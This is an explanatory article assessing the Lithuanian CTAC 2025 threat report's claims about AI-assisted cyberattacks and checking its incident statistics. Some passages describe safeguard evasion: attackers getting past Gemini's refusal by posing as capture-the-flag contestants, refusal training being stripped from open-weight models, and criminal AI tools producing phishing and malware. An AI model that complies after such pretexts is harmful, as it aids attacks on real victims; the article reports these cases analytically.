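# AI and cyberattacks in the international threat report Lithuania published in July 2026

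## What is the report, and who wrote it?

On 2 July 2026 Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre publicised the "CTAC 2025 Yearly Report", a survey of the cyber threats of 2025 that it had prepared with foreign partners. The centre is the agency under the Ministry of National Defence that records and investigates cyberattacks in the country. It is known by its Lithuanian initials, NKSC, but uses NCSC in English, as the British agency does. The report is named after the Cyber Threat Analysis Cell (CTAC), the analysts whose data and judgements it presents. It covers threats ranging from extortion and espionage to politically motivated disruption of websites, but the news coverage centred on artificial intelligence.

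NKSC's director, Antanas Aleknavičius, set that theme in a statement that opens Lrytas' *Tarptautinė kibernetinių grėsmių ataskaita* (2026) ("International cyber threat report"), which the Lithuanian news site posted at 09:42 that morning. He said attacks were becoming faster, more precise and harder to recognise. AI lets attackers gather information about their targets more efficiently, write convincing fraudulent emails and exploit security flaws sooner. He concluded that both criminal groups and state-backed actors can now mount more complex attacks on a larger scale.

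LRT's *Lithuania warns that AI is making cyberattacks faster and harder to detect* (2026) appeared less than two hours later. The public broadcaster took this English-language article from the news agency BNS. BNS repeated the three claims almost word for word but did not name Aleknavičius, and it presented his conclusion as a finding of the report. This was not a misreading, because the analysts make similar statements in their summary, but a reader of the English article could not tell that the wording came from an official's comment to the press.

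LRT's English article called the survey the "2025 Cyber Threats Report" and gave its total of 5,418 incidents without naming the countries they came from, so a reader might take that total for the number of attacks on Lithuania. It is CTAC's own count for a group of countries. The national figure for 2025 is 2,888, which comes from a separate publication, the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *Overview of the Cybersecurity Status in Lithuania* (2026). The ministry compiled that overview from the records of Lithuanian institutions, including NKSC, the police and the data protection inspectorate.

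### The partners

The Regional Cyber Defence Centre (RCDC), part of the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania (NKSC), issued the *CTAC 2025 Yearly Report*, according to the report's last page. That page lists no individual authors and no foreign agency as a co-issuer. The history of the cell helps explain what "prepared with international partners" means.

CTAC began as a pilot in May 2021, two months before the centre that houses it opened. Four experts, from Lithuania, the United States, Georgia and Ukraine, spent a month working out what threat analysis their countries needed and could usefully exchange. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence presented the pilot as the first working part of a regional centre still under construction. The centre's first director, Colonel Romualdas Petkevičius, told the ministry in an interview that it was a joint initiative of Lithuania and the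 United States, funded by the Lithuanian state budget and US support funds. The largest outside contribution at the time came from the Pennsylvania Army National Guard, which had been a partner of Lithuania for 28 years.

The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence announced that Poland had become the fifth member after a board decision in October 2022. The Czech Republic had joined by the time of a partner meeting in late 2024, where the ministry recorded observers from Japan and Finland. According to *About RCDC*, by the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania (NKSC), experts from the partner states work at the RCDC in rotation. They and the Lithuanian staff assess information about breaches, vulnerabilities and trends, and the RCDC passes the results to NKSC, Lithuania's defence establishment and the authorities of the partner states.

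The yearly report has chapters on the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine and the United States, which are all members. Georgia, a founder, has no chapter, and the analysts do not explain why.

How much each partner wrote has to be inferred from the chapters. The Czech chapter relies on incident records from NÚKIB, the country's cybersecurity agency. The Polish chapter gives counts from three national response teams and uses the first person ("we have observed Russian operations"), which suggests that a Polish contributor supplied the text. The Ukrainian figures come from CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team. The American chapter's footnotes cite a research preprint and public web pages of the FBI and of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, so anyone could have compiled it. The report is probably best described as a Lithuanian publication that draws on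 a multinational team and on data from partner agencies. It is not a joint finding of five governments, and the American chapter in particular carries no sign of official US endorsement.

The RCDC is to become the International Cyber Threat Analysis Hub, with room for more partners and more kinds of work. The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania (NKSC) finished a draft memorandum for the hub in June 2025, according to its activity report for that year, *2025-ųjų metų veiklos ataskaita* (2026). The draft was some months late because recruitment and agreement on the text were slow. In September 2025 the RCDC's board heard a plan for analysing threats, hunting for intruders inside networks, and researching the security of products. American support has become less predictable. Delivery of a practice range for industrial systems was delayed until August 2026 after the new US administration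 reviewed its cooperation programmes.

### Why Lithuania hosts it

Petkevičius explained in 2021 that the region lacked a place for day-to-day practical cooperation. NATO already had a cyber defence centre in Estonia, but he described its work as academic and legal research, standard courses and exercises, aimed at protecting the alliance's own systems. The RCDC would focus on the operators of critical infrastructure, the services a country depends on, such as electricity and water.

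Ukraine and Georgia were chosen as partners because of their experience under attack, according to a paper on the centre by Kurk Lietuvai (2023), a programme that brings outside professionals into the Lithuanian government. Foreign hackers had paralysed Georgian state institutions and media in one October attack, and a cyberattack in the winter of 2016 left part of Ukraine without electricity. Kurk Lietuvai argued that the same could happen in Lithuania. For Poland, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine strengthened the case for working together. Its representative, J. Cieszyński, called for more regional initiatives "especially now" that the war had become real, in remarks the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence published.

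NKSC attributes the danger to geography, and told the German-Baltic Chamber of Commerce that hostile neighbours keep the Baltic states under constant pressure. In the Lithuanian intelligence services' 2026 assessment, the State Security Department ranked espionage groups working for hostile states as the greatest threat to the information systems of important Lithuanian organisations. It noted that since December 2025 such groups had also targeted critical infrastructure with the aim of causing destruction.

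Lithuania also has a diplomatic motive. Petkevičius said that the centre demonstrated Lithuanian leadership in cybersecurity, and the country cooperates with Washington on cybersecurity partly through it. A bilateral roadmap for 2025–2029, which the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence announced, includes joint threat analysis. The analysts therefore work for a state with a declared interest in drawing its allies' attention to Russian activity, though that doesn't make their data wrong.

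### The steps of an attack

Readers need to know what attackers do, and in what order, to judge the claims about AI. A break-in usually has four steps, though attackers skip some and repeat others.

A cyberattack begins with reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. An attacker may read a company's website and its employees' public profiles to learn who handles payments, or scan the internet for machines that run a particular program. Scanning can start soon after a flaw becomes public. On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a severe flaw that became known as React2Shell. The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania says in its yearly report that attackers were probing for vulnerable servers and trying to break into them within hours of the disclosure.

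The next stage is initial access, when the attacker first gets into the victim's systems. Attackers can do this by deceiving someone. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain access, data or money, and spear-phishing is phishing tailored to one person or organisation. Attackers also deceive people by telephone. In 2025 criminals rang IT workers at companies that used Salesforce, a service for storing customer records, pretended that an urgent fault needed attention, and persuaded them to approve a malicious application. Salesforce is software as a service (SaaS), which means that a supplier hosts the programs and data and customers use them over the internet. The attack did not require a flaw in the software or, in the analysts' judgement, any sophistication.

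Attackers can also get in through the software itself. A vulnerability is a security flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working way to use it. The maker normally fixes the flaw with an update, or patch, which protects only customers who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has published a patch. Favourite targets include edge devices, the machines that face the internet at the border of a network, such as firewalls and the gateways employees use to log in from home. An attacker who controls one can watch traffic, collect passwords and move further into the network, and the owner often keeps few records there that would reveal the intrusion.

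The first machine an attacker reaches seldom holds what he wants, so the third step is to spread inside the network, collecting more passwords, taking over more important accounts and preparing ways to return. This can be slow and quiet. F5, an American maker of equipment that directs internet traffic for large organisations, disclosed in 2025 that an intruder had been inside its systems. The CTAC analysts suspect the intruder of working for the Chinese state and say the access lasted at least twelve months before anyone noticed.

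The final step is the purpose of the attack, theft or disruption. At F5, the intruder took source code and information about flaws that the company had not yet made public. Other attackers install ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Many of them also copy the data first and threaten to publish it. The criminals in the Salesforce case copied customer records without locking them and demanded money to keep them private. The group that claimed the attack listed 91 organisations as victims. Some attackers only want to cause destruction, such as the one that used data-wiping software against a Polish energy company in late 2025.

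Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks are very common and don't require breaking into a system first. Many machines flood a website or service with traffic so that others cannot use it. When the flood stops, the site generally works again. Hacktivists, people who attack computer systems to make a political point, usually use DDoS. State-backed actors, groups that attack for a government or with its support, more often want lasting access and information, while criminal groups want money. These categories overlap, since some hacktivists serve a state's interests and some states steal money.

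The director's three claims cover only two of these steps, reconnaissance and initial access. Better information about targets helps with reconnaissance, while convincing emails and quicker use of flaws each serve one of the two routes to initial access. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound on request, could plausibly speed up all three while a human attacker stays in charge. The director made no claim about the spread inside a network or the theft at the end. Those steps matter more for AI agents, which are models that plan and take a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human input between them. His claims also do not bear directly on DDoS attacks, which made up the largest single share of the incidents CTAC counted.

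### A report on 2025, read in 2026

In a threat report, analysts look back over a period, count what they can, pick out trends and advise defenders where to focus. It is the slowest product of a body like the RCDC. The centre also sends its partners short information sheets and indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack that defenders can search for in their own records, such as the address of a server the attackers control. These lose their value in weeks. A yearly report serves people who set priorities and budgets, and journalists, who report parts of it to the public. The CTAC analysts address their closing advice to cybersecurity specialists. Their earlier work, on the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania's *Reports* page, includes studies of Russia's offensive capabilities and of threats to infrastructure around the Baltic Sea.

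The report covers the calendar year 2025. The analysts were still writing in 2026, since they mention an update of 27 January to their information on one flaw. NKSC did not publicise the report until July, so its predictions for 2026 reached the public when half the year had gone. This delay is a limitation because AI changes quickly, and a statement about what attackers "increasingly" do refers to the models available in 2025.

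In Lithuania, NKSC registered 1,172 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, down from 2,451 in the same months of 2025, according to Lrytas' *NKSC įvardijo dažniausias kibernetines grėsmes Lietuvoje* (2026). Most of the drop was in fraud, which fell from 1,223 incidents to 354. The defence ministry had attributed an earlier fall, in 2025, partly to the blocking of malicious web addresses, and warned that some victims do not report incidents. A lower count is compatible with attacks that are faster and harder to recognise, but it fits less well with the director's remark about larger scale, at least in Lithuania.

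## What does the report say about AI, and on what evidence?

The CTAC analysts make their broadest claims about AI in one paragraph of the report's summary. They call AI a "force multiplier", a military term for something that lets the same people do more, and list the tasks for which attackers increasingly used generative models in 2025. A section of about two pages on "AI-driven offense" adds detail, and shorter remarks appear in the passages on phishing, the United States and the outlook for 2026.

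The report lists phishing first. According to the analysts, models helped attackers write convincing messages in several languages, which removes an old warning sign, clumsy writing by criminals who barely know the language. The analysts write that at the start of 2025 people could still recognise AI-written messages fairly easily by their errors or unnatural tone, but that this had become much harder by the end of the year.

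Attackers also used AI models to automate reconnaissance and "target profiling", which means picking out details that would help an attack on a particular person or company. The analysts say AI sped up triage, which is sorting a long list of known vulnerabilities to find those worth attacking, and helped attackers adapt existing exploit code to a particular target more quickly. Both tasks start from a flaw that someone has already found, so this claim does not extend to AI discovering new flaws by itself. The analysts add that from mid-2025 some malware contained prewritten queries to an AI model, which then handled tasks the attacker would otherwise have done by hand.

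The report concludes that AI lowered the cost of personalised attacks and increased their scale. If a tailored email takes an afternoon of research, a criminal can profit only by sending it to a valuable target, but if it takes minutes, a small firm's bookkeeper becomes a profitable target too. However, the report gives no figure for the cost of an attack with or without AI.

### What the news coverage left out

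Two remarks in the body of the report suggest a more limited role for AI. The analysts open their chapter on trends by saying that AI-driven cybercrime was active in 2025 but "not as much as predicted". There they stress shifts towards exploiting vulnerabilities and abusing OAuth, as in the Salesforce case. OAuth lets a user give one application access to data held in another. In the section on AI, they write that attackers used it to make initial access and data theft easier and quicker "rather than to create new types of attacks".

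Neither LRT nor Lrytas reported these remarks. Lrytas wrote that generative AI had already become an everyday tool of cybercriminals, and in its headline that AI and vulnerable internet systems were changing the nature of cyberattacks. The first statement has some support, since the analysts list AI among the methods that entered the attackers' "mainstream". The headline is harder to reconcile with their view that the types of attack stayed the same.

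Lrytas also wrote that, according to the report, technical protection alone is no longer enough because AI is improving so quickly. The analysts do say in their closing note that security depends on more than technical defences, but they attribute this to digital systems becoming more interconnected. Their recommendations chapter does not mention AI.

The journalists are only partly to blame for this. The analysts left both qualifications out of their summary, and the NKSC director left them out of his statement, so a reporter working from either would not have seen them.

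The analysts do not name the prediction that AI-driven crime fell short of, but earlier forecasts give an idea of what they may have had in mind. In the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania's *CTAC 2023 Yearly Report*, the cell's outlook for 2024 included malware that could adapt in real time to get past defences and ransomware tailored to a particular victim's situation. Estonia's cybersecurity agency, RIA, treated AI-written attack code as an established fact before 2025 began, saying in *What to expect in cyberspace in 2025* that such code had featured in attacks on Estonian heating plants and water stations after the Israel-Hamas conflict broke out in 2023. The remark about 2025 is believable if the comparison is with malware that rewrites itself to escape detection, but nobody can check it without a named forecast or a number.

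### What the footnotes support

Two of the three footnotes in the section on AI cite the same article, published by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. The team asked two AI tools marketed to criminals, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, for phishing emails, ransom notes and simple malicious programs, and the tools produced them. Unit 42 also reported that each tool had several hundred subscribers or registered users, but it did not trace any attacks to either. The article is therefore good evidence that novices can obtain such material, but only weak evidence of what attackers did with it.

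CTAC uses Unit 42's article loosely in places. The section includes a screenshot of a data-theft script that KawaiiGPT produced. The caption gives no source but matches one in Unit 42's article word for word, so the screenshot almost certainly comes from Unit 42's test, though a reader could easily take it for CTAC's own. The analysts also write that criminals "started selling" AI models in 2025, but Unit 42 dates the original WormGPT, which its maker sold by subscription, to July 2023. The analysts present both tools as variants that criminals built from open-source models, whereas Unit 42 left that question open. The makers of WormGPT 4 will not say whether they trained a model or merely found a reliable way to bypass an existing model's safeguards.

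The timeline for phishing has a similar problem. Unit 42 says that the 2023 WormGPT already wrote fluent, professional-sounding messages without the awkward phrasing of traditional phishing. If so, errors were not a reliable sign of AI text at the start of 2025. The analysts may have noticed only the badly written examples, because readers have no reason to suspect that a well-written message came from a machine. They describe no test in which people or software tried to tell AI-written messages from human ones.

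The remaining footnote cites better evidence, although the analysts use little of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) draws partly on attackers' requests to Gemini, Google's AI model. CTAC cites it to show that attackers talk their way past safeguards. In one case, a group with links to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The group then said it was taking part in a "capture-the-flag" contest, in which security enthusiasts attack practice systems, and received useful advice. Google pointed out that the same questions from a real contestant would have been harmless, which makes such requests difficult to screen.

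The same article contains examples that would have supported other claims in CTAC's summary. One North Korean group had Gemini write work-related excuses in Spanish, apparently to help deceive its targets. Another North Korean group used it to research exploits, and a group with suspected links to China used it for early research on targets. These are observations of real attackers, which Unit 42's article lacks. However, a company that runs a model can see what an attacker requests but usually can't see whether the resulting email fooled anyone or how much time using the model saved.

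Google's position on new types of attack is less settled than CTAC's. The Google Threat Intelligence Group repeatedly said that misuse of Gemini gave attackers productivity gains rather than novel capabilities, which agrees with CTAC. Yet it opened the article by announcing that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying a new kind of malware that queries a model while it runs. Some of the programs it listed were still experimental. CTAC's judgement fits most of what Google saw in 2025, but CTAC's analysts mention this malware in the last paragraph of their section without asking whether it is an exception.

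Google updated its findings before the CTAC report was published. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 12 February, reported productivity gains for attackers in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025. This supports the summary's claims about reconnaissance more directly than anything CTAC cites. A later instalment, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, is titled "From Prompting to Autonomy", which suggests that Google's emphasis has shifted since the year CTAC describes.

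The chapter on the United States has two further notes on passages about AI. One cites a general page of FBI alerts for 2025 in support of a warning about deepfakes, fabricated recordings that imitate a real person's face or voice. The other follows a sentence about defending against "emerging AI-enabled cyber operations" and cites a paper by Vanlyssel (2025), in *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The paper is about Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the attacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. It does not discuss AI, and its title page is dated October 2024. It supports the remarks in the same paragraph about outdated software and poorly separated networks, so the analysts may have meant the note for those.

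The report gives the least support for two of the director's three points, that AI automated reconnaissance and that it sped up work on exploits. Both appear in one sentence of the summary, without a footnote, and the analysts do not return to either in later chapters.

### What CTAC observed for itself

The analysts usually say when they have investigated something. For example, they describe how hacktivists announced a leak from the Lithuanian Military Academy and how the documents turned out to come from public archives. They describe no comparable case involving AI. The closest is in the passage on phishing, where they say that attackers use "AI-curated email responses" and that CTAC and news outlets recorded incidents. They do not reproduce a message, name a victim or explain how anyone established that a model had written the text.

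CTAC's analysts sorted their 5,418 incidents into DDoS attacks, ransomware, compromises, leaks and defacements, which are unauthorised changes to a website. None of these categories records whether the attacker used AI. Phishing is not a category either, so the data do not show how many ransomware attacks began with a deceptive email, or how many of those emails were written by a model. The national totals also give no clear sign of AI's effect, as they rose in Poland and Ukraine but fell in Lithuania and the Czech Republic.

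Of the five country chapters, only the American one mentions AI. The omission is most surprising in the Ukrainian chapter, which leaves out what was probably the best-documented use of AI against any of CTAC's partners in 2025. The Google Threat Intelligence Group had found a Russian state-backed group attacking Ukraine in June with malware that queries an AI model. CERT-UA, which supplied the chapter's figures, had also reported the malware, but CTAC dates the first observations of such programs to August.

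The analysts also describe no role for AI in the year's most serious attacks, including the F5 break-in, the Salesforce thefts and the attacks on Microsoft SharePoint, a program that organisations use to share documents. The SharePoint attackers combined four vulnerabilities, and break-ins followed within hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. The analysts do mention "AI-curated phishing emails" in connection with North Koreans who obtained remote IT jobs under false pretences, but they cite no source.

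The attackers may have used AI even though these accounts don't mention it. An email or a piece of code seldom shows how it was produced, and investigators look mainly for how the intruder got in and what they took. This also makes it hard to establish that AI use grew. If AI-written messages have become hard to recognise, as the analysts believe, analysts can't reliably count them by reading messages. The companies that run the models can see more of how they are used, so the Google article is stronger evidence here than anything CTAC collected.

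### Do open models lack safeguards?

In the section, the analysts overgeneralize when they write that open-source generative models have no safety rails "by design" and that requests for code or phishing text work at once.

An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. Before releasing these models, many developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Some developers also release versions without that training, and those fit CTAC's description. Someone with the weights can also undo the training by training the model further on examples in which it complies, until it largely stops refusing. Unit 42 similarly describes malicious models as the work of people who deliberately remove ethical constraints and safety filters.

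Google could close the accounts of the people who deceived Gemini and then adjust both the model and the filters around it. Nobody can do that to an open model running on a criminal's own computer. The analysts are thus right that open models are useful to criminals, but wrong that this is because the models lack safeguards. The reason matters because developers can try to make a model's refusals harder to remove. Unit 42 calls on them to test their models against hostile use before release, which would make little sense if open models had no safeguards.

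### The claims and their evidence

The ratings below apply to the evidence that Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre published or cited for 2025. A weak rating means the report gives little reason to believe a claim, but the claim may still be true.

| Claim | Evidence in the report | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers write convincing phishing in many languages | A company's tests of two criminal tools; a page of FBI alerts; one North Korean example without a source | Good that it is possible, weak on how common it was |
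| AI-written messages became much harder to recognise during 2025 | No test or sample; the cited article describes fluent messages in 2023 | Weak |
| AI automates reconnaissance and target profiling | One sentence in the summary, with no footnote or case | Weak, though a source cited for another point contains cases |
| AI speeds up the sorting of vulnerabilities and adapting of exploits | The same sentence; no AI role in the accounts of major flaws | Weak |
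| Some malware queries an AI model | No footnote; a source cited for another point documents several programs | Good that it exists, nothing on its share of attacks |
| AI lowers the cost of each personalised attack | No cost figures | Plausible, unmeasured |
| Open models have no safety rails by design | No source that supports it as a general rule | Wrong for many models |
| AI-driven crime was less active than predicted | No forecast named and no count | Impossible to check |
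| AI made access and theft quicker without creating new types of attack | The analysts' judgement; most of the cases in the cited Google article fit | Moderate, for 2025 only |

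## What did the report count, and can its figures be trusted?

The director of Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre (NKSC) said AI lets attackers operate on a larger scale, so its effects might show up in the incident data. According to NKSC, CTAC tracked 5,418 incidents in 2025 across the five countries with chapters in the report. The analysts give the types of attack only as percentages, so the numbers below are approximations calculated by multiplying each percentage by 5,418.

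| Type of attack | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 44.4% | 2,406 |
| Ransomware | 40.1% | 2,173 |
| Compromises | 14.9% | 807 |
| Leaks | 0.4% | 22 |
| Defacements | 0.3% | 16 |

It is unclear what the report counts as a "compromise". Beneath their chart, the analysts treat compromises as unauthorised access in general. But when they introduce the total, they list only "SCADA system compromises", meaning break-ins to the systems that control industrial equipment such as pumps. Elsewhere they describe hacktivists' claims of SCADA breaches as largely unverified. If the narrower definition is right, many of those 807 incidents may be unverified claims, and a break-in like the one at F5 would not clearly belong in the data.

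The analysts also assign every incident to one of ten sectors. Government comes first with 1,577 attacks, or 29%, followed by technology with 1,027, manufacturing with 861, transport with 519 and finance with 496. Healthcare had 379, energy 352, the chemical industry and water supply 75 each, and research 57. These figures add up to 5,418. But education and the media have no category, although the analysts name both as targets. They may have put those victims in the nearest sector or left them out.

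The report gives no CTAC total for 2024, so the cell's own data can't show whether attacks became more frequent. The director's remark about scale must be based on something else.

### How CTAC learns of attacks

A national agency counts the incidents that victims report to it and those that its own monitoring detects. CTAC cannot require an American hospital or a Polish factory to report incidents, so it presumably relies heavily on public information. The analysts do not describe their method, but they mention some of their sources. They compare the DDoS attacks that hacktivists publicised in their own channels with the target list of DDoSia, the software that volunteers for the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) use to flood websites. For ransomware in the Czech Republic, they cite Ransomware.live, a website that compiles victims' names from the criminals' own pages.

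Hacktivists announce their attacks because attention is most of what they gain from them. Ransomware gangs name victims on leak sites to put pressure on those who have not paid. Spies, like the intruder at F5, avoid publicity. A count that depends on announcements will therefore include most hacktivist attacks, many ransomware attacks and very little espionage. The analysts' finding that DDoS and ransomware made up more than 84% of incidents probably reflects, in large part, which attackers publicize their attacks.

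Announcements are also unreliable. The group TwoNet claimed to have broken into the control system of a Danish waterworks that turned out to be a honeypot, a decoy built to attract attackers. Other groups reused screenshots from earlier events. The analysts exposed or reported several such cases and sometimes write of "confirmed" attacks, so they do check claims. But they do not say how many of the 5,418 they confirmed.

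Lithuanian records allow a rough test of the method. The analysts place 53% of "all the recorded incidents" in Ukraine, 18.6% in Poland and 11.6% in Lithuania. These percentages must refer only to DDoS attacks, the subject of the passage. If they covered all 5,418 incidents, about 910 would remain for the United States and the Czech Republic together, but CTAC counts 1,683 ransomware attacks in the United States alone. Lithuania's 11.6% share of the 2,406 DDoS attacks would be about 279, while NKSC registered only 74 service disruptions of any kind that year.

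For ransomware, CTAC's count is the lower one. CTAC lists one attack in Lithuania, by a group called BlackNevas. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says the country's data protection inspectorate received 223 notifications of personal data breaches in 2025. Cyber incidents caused 29% of them, or about 65, and 16% of those involved ransomware, or about ten. Some of the ten may stem from a single attack on a shared supplier, or from attacks on companies abroad that held Lithuanians' data. Even so, CTAC probably missed most of the ransomware attacks that affected Lithuanians.

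Both gaps have ordinary explanations. Hacktivists may announce a successful attack on a website that withstood the traffic and had nothing to report to NKSC. A company that pays a ransom promptly may never appear on a leak site. The Lithuanian police count criminal offences, and most of those reported to them are fraud and unauthorised access, so they put ransomware and DDoS together at less than 1% of the country's cybercrime.

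### Figures that disagree

The largest discrepancy within the report concerns ransomware. A 40.1% share of all incidents would be about 2,173 attacks, but in the passage on ransomware the analysts count 1,701 for the year, which is 31.4%. The difference of about 472 attacks is unaccounted for.

The smaller total does not match its own parts either. The analysts count 1,683 attacks in the United States, 25 in the Czech Republic, three in Ukraine and one in Lithuania:

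1,683 + 25 + 3 + 1 = 1,712

This sum exceeds 1,701 by 11 even without Poland, for which the analysts give no number. They say five groups attacked Poland, so the true sum must be at least 1,717. The Czech figure may come from Ransomware.live, which the analysts cite beside it, and the others from CTAC's own records. Mixing two sources would explain an excess of this size.

The counts for individual gangs differ too. Qilin, the most active, has 229 attacks in the passage on ransomware and 331 in a later table. Akira's count rises from 189 to 230, and Cl0p's from 134 to 147. Together the three gangs have 552 attacks in the passage and 708 in the table, an increase of 28%. The total of 2,173 is also 28% higher than 1,701. This suggests that the analysts used two sets of data, one broader than the other, perhaps because it covered more months or more countries. The matching percentages could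 be a coincidence, since the increases for individual gangs range from 10% for Cl0p to 45% for Qilin, but a difference in scope would explain both discrepancies.

The analysts write, without citing a source, that in the first half of 2025 Poland suffered more ransomware attacks than any other country, including the United States, with about 6% of the world's total. In their own data, the United States accounts for 98.94% of the attacks in the region. Both figures can be right only if they are counts of different things. A security company that counts the attempts its software blocks on customers' computers could well rank Poland first, while a list of victims named by criminals would still consist mostly of American firms.

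The report gives 1,577 as both the number of attacks on governments and the number of attacks by NoName057(16). These cannot be the same attacks, because the analysts say the group also targets media and infrastructure, and other groups attack governments. A copying error is more likely than two separate counts agreeing by chance. The figure for NoName057(16) is probably the wrong one, because the ten sectors add up to the correct total with the government figure included.

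The shares in a chart of hacktivist targets add up to 102.9%, with Ukraine at 56%, Poland at 20%, Lithuania at 14.9%, the United States at 8% and the Czech Republic at 4%. A share of 12% for Lithuania would make the total exactly 100% and is close to the 11.6% given in the text. The 14.9% may have been copied by mistake from the other chart, where it is the share of compromises. In the Lithuanian chapter, the analysts say that 1,551 social engineering incidents (attempts to deceive people into giving up data or access) made up 49% of the 2,888 incidents that NKSC recorded. The correct figure is 53.7%, and the defence ministry gives about 54%.

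Careless editing explains most of these errors better than an intent to mislead. For example, a fragment of the paragraph that introduces the 5,418 incidents appears hundreds of lines from where it belongs, at the end of the account of the F5 break-in. The errors don't change most of the rankings. Ransomware comes second to DDoS with either total, Qilin is the most active gang in both counts, and the United States has nearly all the ransomware victims. The percentages are not reliable enough for finer comparisons, such as how close ransomware came to DDoS.

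### Phishing or software flaws?

The analysts also contradict themselves about the main way attackers got in, which bears directly on AI. In their summary and in the passage on phishing, they say it was phishing. But in the chapter on trends they write that the threats of 2025 "centered on vulnerability exploitation as an initial access vector", and in the chapter on threat actors they again call software flaws the primary route and describe a shift away from more traditional methods.

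The statements could refer to different groups of attacks. Phishing may be the most common route overall, because it is cheap and criminals use it against everyone, while exploitation of vulnerabilities dominates the serious break-ins that analysts investigate in detail. The chapter on trends fits this reading, since it attributes "all major incidents of 2025" to vulnerabilities. But that claim is too strong, because the Salesforce thefts, which the analysts list among the year's most notorious events, began with telephone calls.

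CTAC's five categories don't show whether more break-ins start with phishing or with the exploitation of a security flaw, because none of them records how the attacker got in. The analysts cite the American company Verizon, which found that the share of breaches involving "system intrusion" rose from 36% to 53%. That category covers complex break-ins in general, including some with stolen passwords, so the increase does not show that exploitation overtook phishing. Which of the two is more common determines whether AI-written emails or the speed of exploitation is the greater concern.

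### The national counts

The country chapters use the national agencies' own figures, and the 5,418 incidents are not their sum. Ukraine's count alone is higher than that.

| Country | Incidents in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Main explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 268,810 | up 141% | Better detection and monitoring, among other things |
| Ukraine | 5,927 | up 37.4% | None in the report |
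| Lithuania | 2,888 | down 25% | Blocking of malicious sites and greater awareness |
| Czech Republic | 203 | lowest in three years | Far fewer DDoS incidents |

Poland recorded more than 1,300 times as many incidents as the Czech Republic, though its population is only three to four times as large. The two countries are counting different things, since no difference in the threat could explain so large a gap. NÚKIB, the Czech agency, analyses each report it receives, classifies it as an incident, a lesser "event" or irrelevant, and uses a decree and an internal method to determine how serious it is. Poland adds up the cases of three national response teams, one of which, CSIRT NASK, handled 97% of the total.

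The Polish increase came entirely from CSIRT NASK, whose count rose from 103,449 to 260,793. The government's team, CSIRT GOV, recorded 24% fewer incidents than in 2024, and the military team recorded about 18% more, though its 2025 figure is a round 5,000. If attacks across Poland had more than doubled, the government team would probably have recorded an increase too. The figures are more consistent with CSIRT NASK having expanded what it detects and registers, which the Polish chapter gives as part of the explanation.

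Ukraine's total rose by more than a third over the year, but its response team, CERT-UA, reported falls at every level of severity in the second half of 2025. The team recorded no critical incidents in that period, according to UNN's *No critical cyber incidents recorded in Ukraine by the end of 2025*. High-level incidents fell by 17%, medium-level ones by 2% and low-level ones by 87%.

Lithuanian officials have credited public awareness for both a rise and a fall in the count. BNS's *Cybersecurity report records more attacks against Lithuania* (2025) reports that the count rose by 63% in 2024, from 2,378 to 3,874, and that officials attributed this in that year's national report to public awareness and a better understanding of the duty to report, not to a greater threat. When the count fell in 2025, the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence again credited growing awareness, this time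 for preventing incidents. Because awareness can both increase reporting and prevent incidents, the count is a weak measure of how many attacks took place.

The number of incidents kept falling in 2026. NKSC registered 2,888 incidents in 2025. The first nine months had 2,451, an average of 817 a quarter, and the last quarter had 437. The first nine months of 2026 had 1,172, an average of 391 a quarter. Most of the drop therefore happened before 2026 began, if NKSC counted the same way throughout. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because Lrytas gives 1,223 cases of fraud for the first nine months of 2025, while the CTAC report gives 907 cases of illegal activities and fraud for the whole year. NKSC must have changed its categories or moved incidents between them.

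### Why fewer incidents need not mean less harm

Of the 2,888 incidents NKSC counted in 2025, it classed 2,489 as near misses, 380 as minor and 19 as major. In 2,118 of the incidents, criminals used foreign hosting companies' infrastructure to publish or spread malicious content, such as fraudulent websites. The total therefore depends mainly on how many such sites NKSC registers, and ten fake bank pages can add more to it than a month-long intrusion into a ministry.

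Blocking reduces the official count without reducing the number of attempts. NKSC blocked more than 70,000 malicious domains in 2025, and its filter stopped connections to harmful addresses about 50,000 times a day, nearly five times as often as in 2024. Telephone operators blocked 63% more fraudulent calls, and the communications regulator took this increase as a sign of both better protection and a more intense threat. Attackers may well have been trying harder while the official count went down, as one would expect if AI made attempts easier. But better filters alone would also produce more blocking, and the figures do not separate the two explanations.

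Police recorded 7% fewer frauds in 2025, but the public lost about €20.5 million, roughly half a million euros more than the year before. LRT's *Lithuania cyber attacks fall overall, but breaches in organisations nearly double* (2026) gives total losses of €58.8 million, but in the ministry's overview that is the amount criminals tried to obtain. Banks and others stopped more than half of it.

That article's headline refers to the most worrying figure in the overview, the 81% rise in incidents in the information systems of Lithuanian companies and other organisations. These incidents rose from 155 to 280 while the national total fell by a quarter. The ministry blames human error and lack of vigilance. Major incidents also rose, from three in 2024 to 19. In these cases attackers reach important systems, so the increase, if real, would matter more than a fall in fake websites.

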